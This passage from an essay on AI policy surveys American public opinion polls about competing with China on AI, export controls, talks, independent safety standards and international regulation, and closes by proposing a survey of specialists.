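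However, people who support caution do not necessarily support talks. The most popular answer in the AI Policy Institute's poll was for America to impose limits on other countries, which is closer to coercion than to cooperation. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In an NPR, Chicago Council and Ipsos poll described in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026), about seven in ten Americans would bar sales of sensitive high-tech products to China. Yet when American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 Americans about a possible deal with China, they preferred one that increased economic cooperation to one that further separated the two economies, by 66% to 12%. Many voters seem to want roughly the administration's mix of talks and controls.

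Polls also seem to disagree about how much Americans care about beating China, mostly because pollsters count the answers differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China on AI "extremely" or "very" important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of adults rated American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The figures are much higher when pollsters count everyone who called it important. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a panel of 2,000 people,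 also found that a large majority considered it important for America to lead China.

People can want both AI safety and a lead over China, even when they can't have both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". In the same poll, 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, though 81% put safety before staying ahead, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults that month, found that most wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The United States could slow down and stay ahead for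 a while by using up some of its lead, but to do so indefinitely it would need China to slow down too. These voters therefore have a reason to want binding limits, whether or not they have thought about a treaty.

Americans are less enthusiastic when researchers ask directly about international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. A president who read the 79% figure as a mandate for a treaty could therefore find less public support than expected.

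By about three to one, Americans also told Pew that China was ahead of the United States in AI, a belief that would surprise experts on both sides of the debate. Tests in 2026 put American models several months ahead. It is hard to guess how learning about these results would affect voters' views on talks. Some might feel safe enough to negotiate, while others might want to protect the American lead.

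Kimmel's survey of thirteen people is still the closest thing to a poll of specialists on cooperating with China. A larger survey could ask former officials and AI engineers to estimate e and D for each of the five kinds of engagement, and then ask how far each estimate would have to move before they changed their minds.
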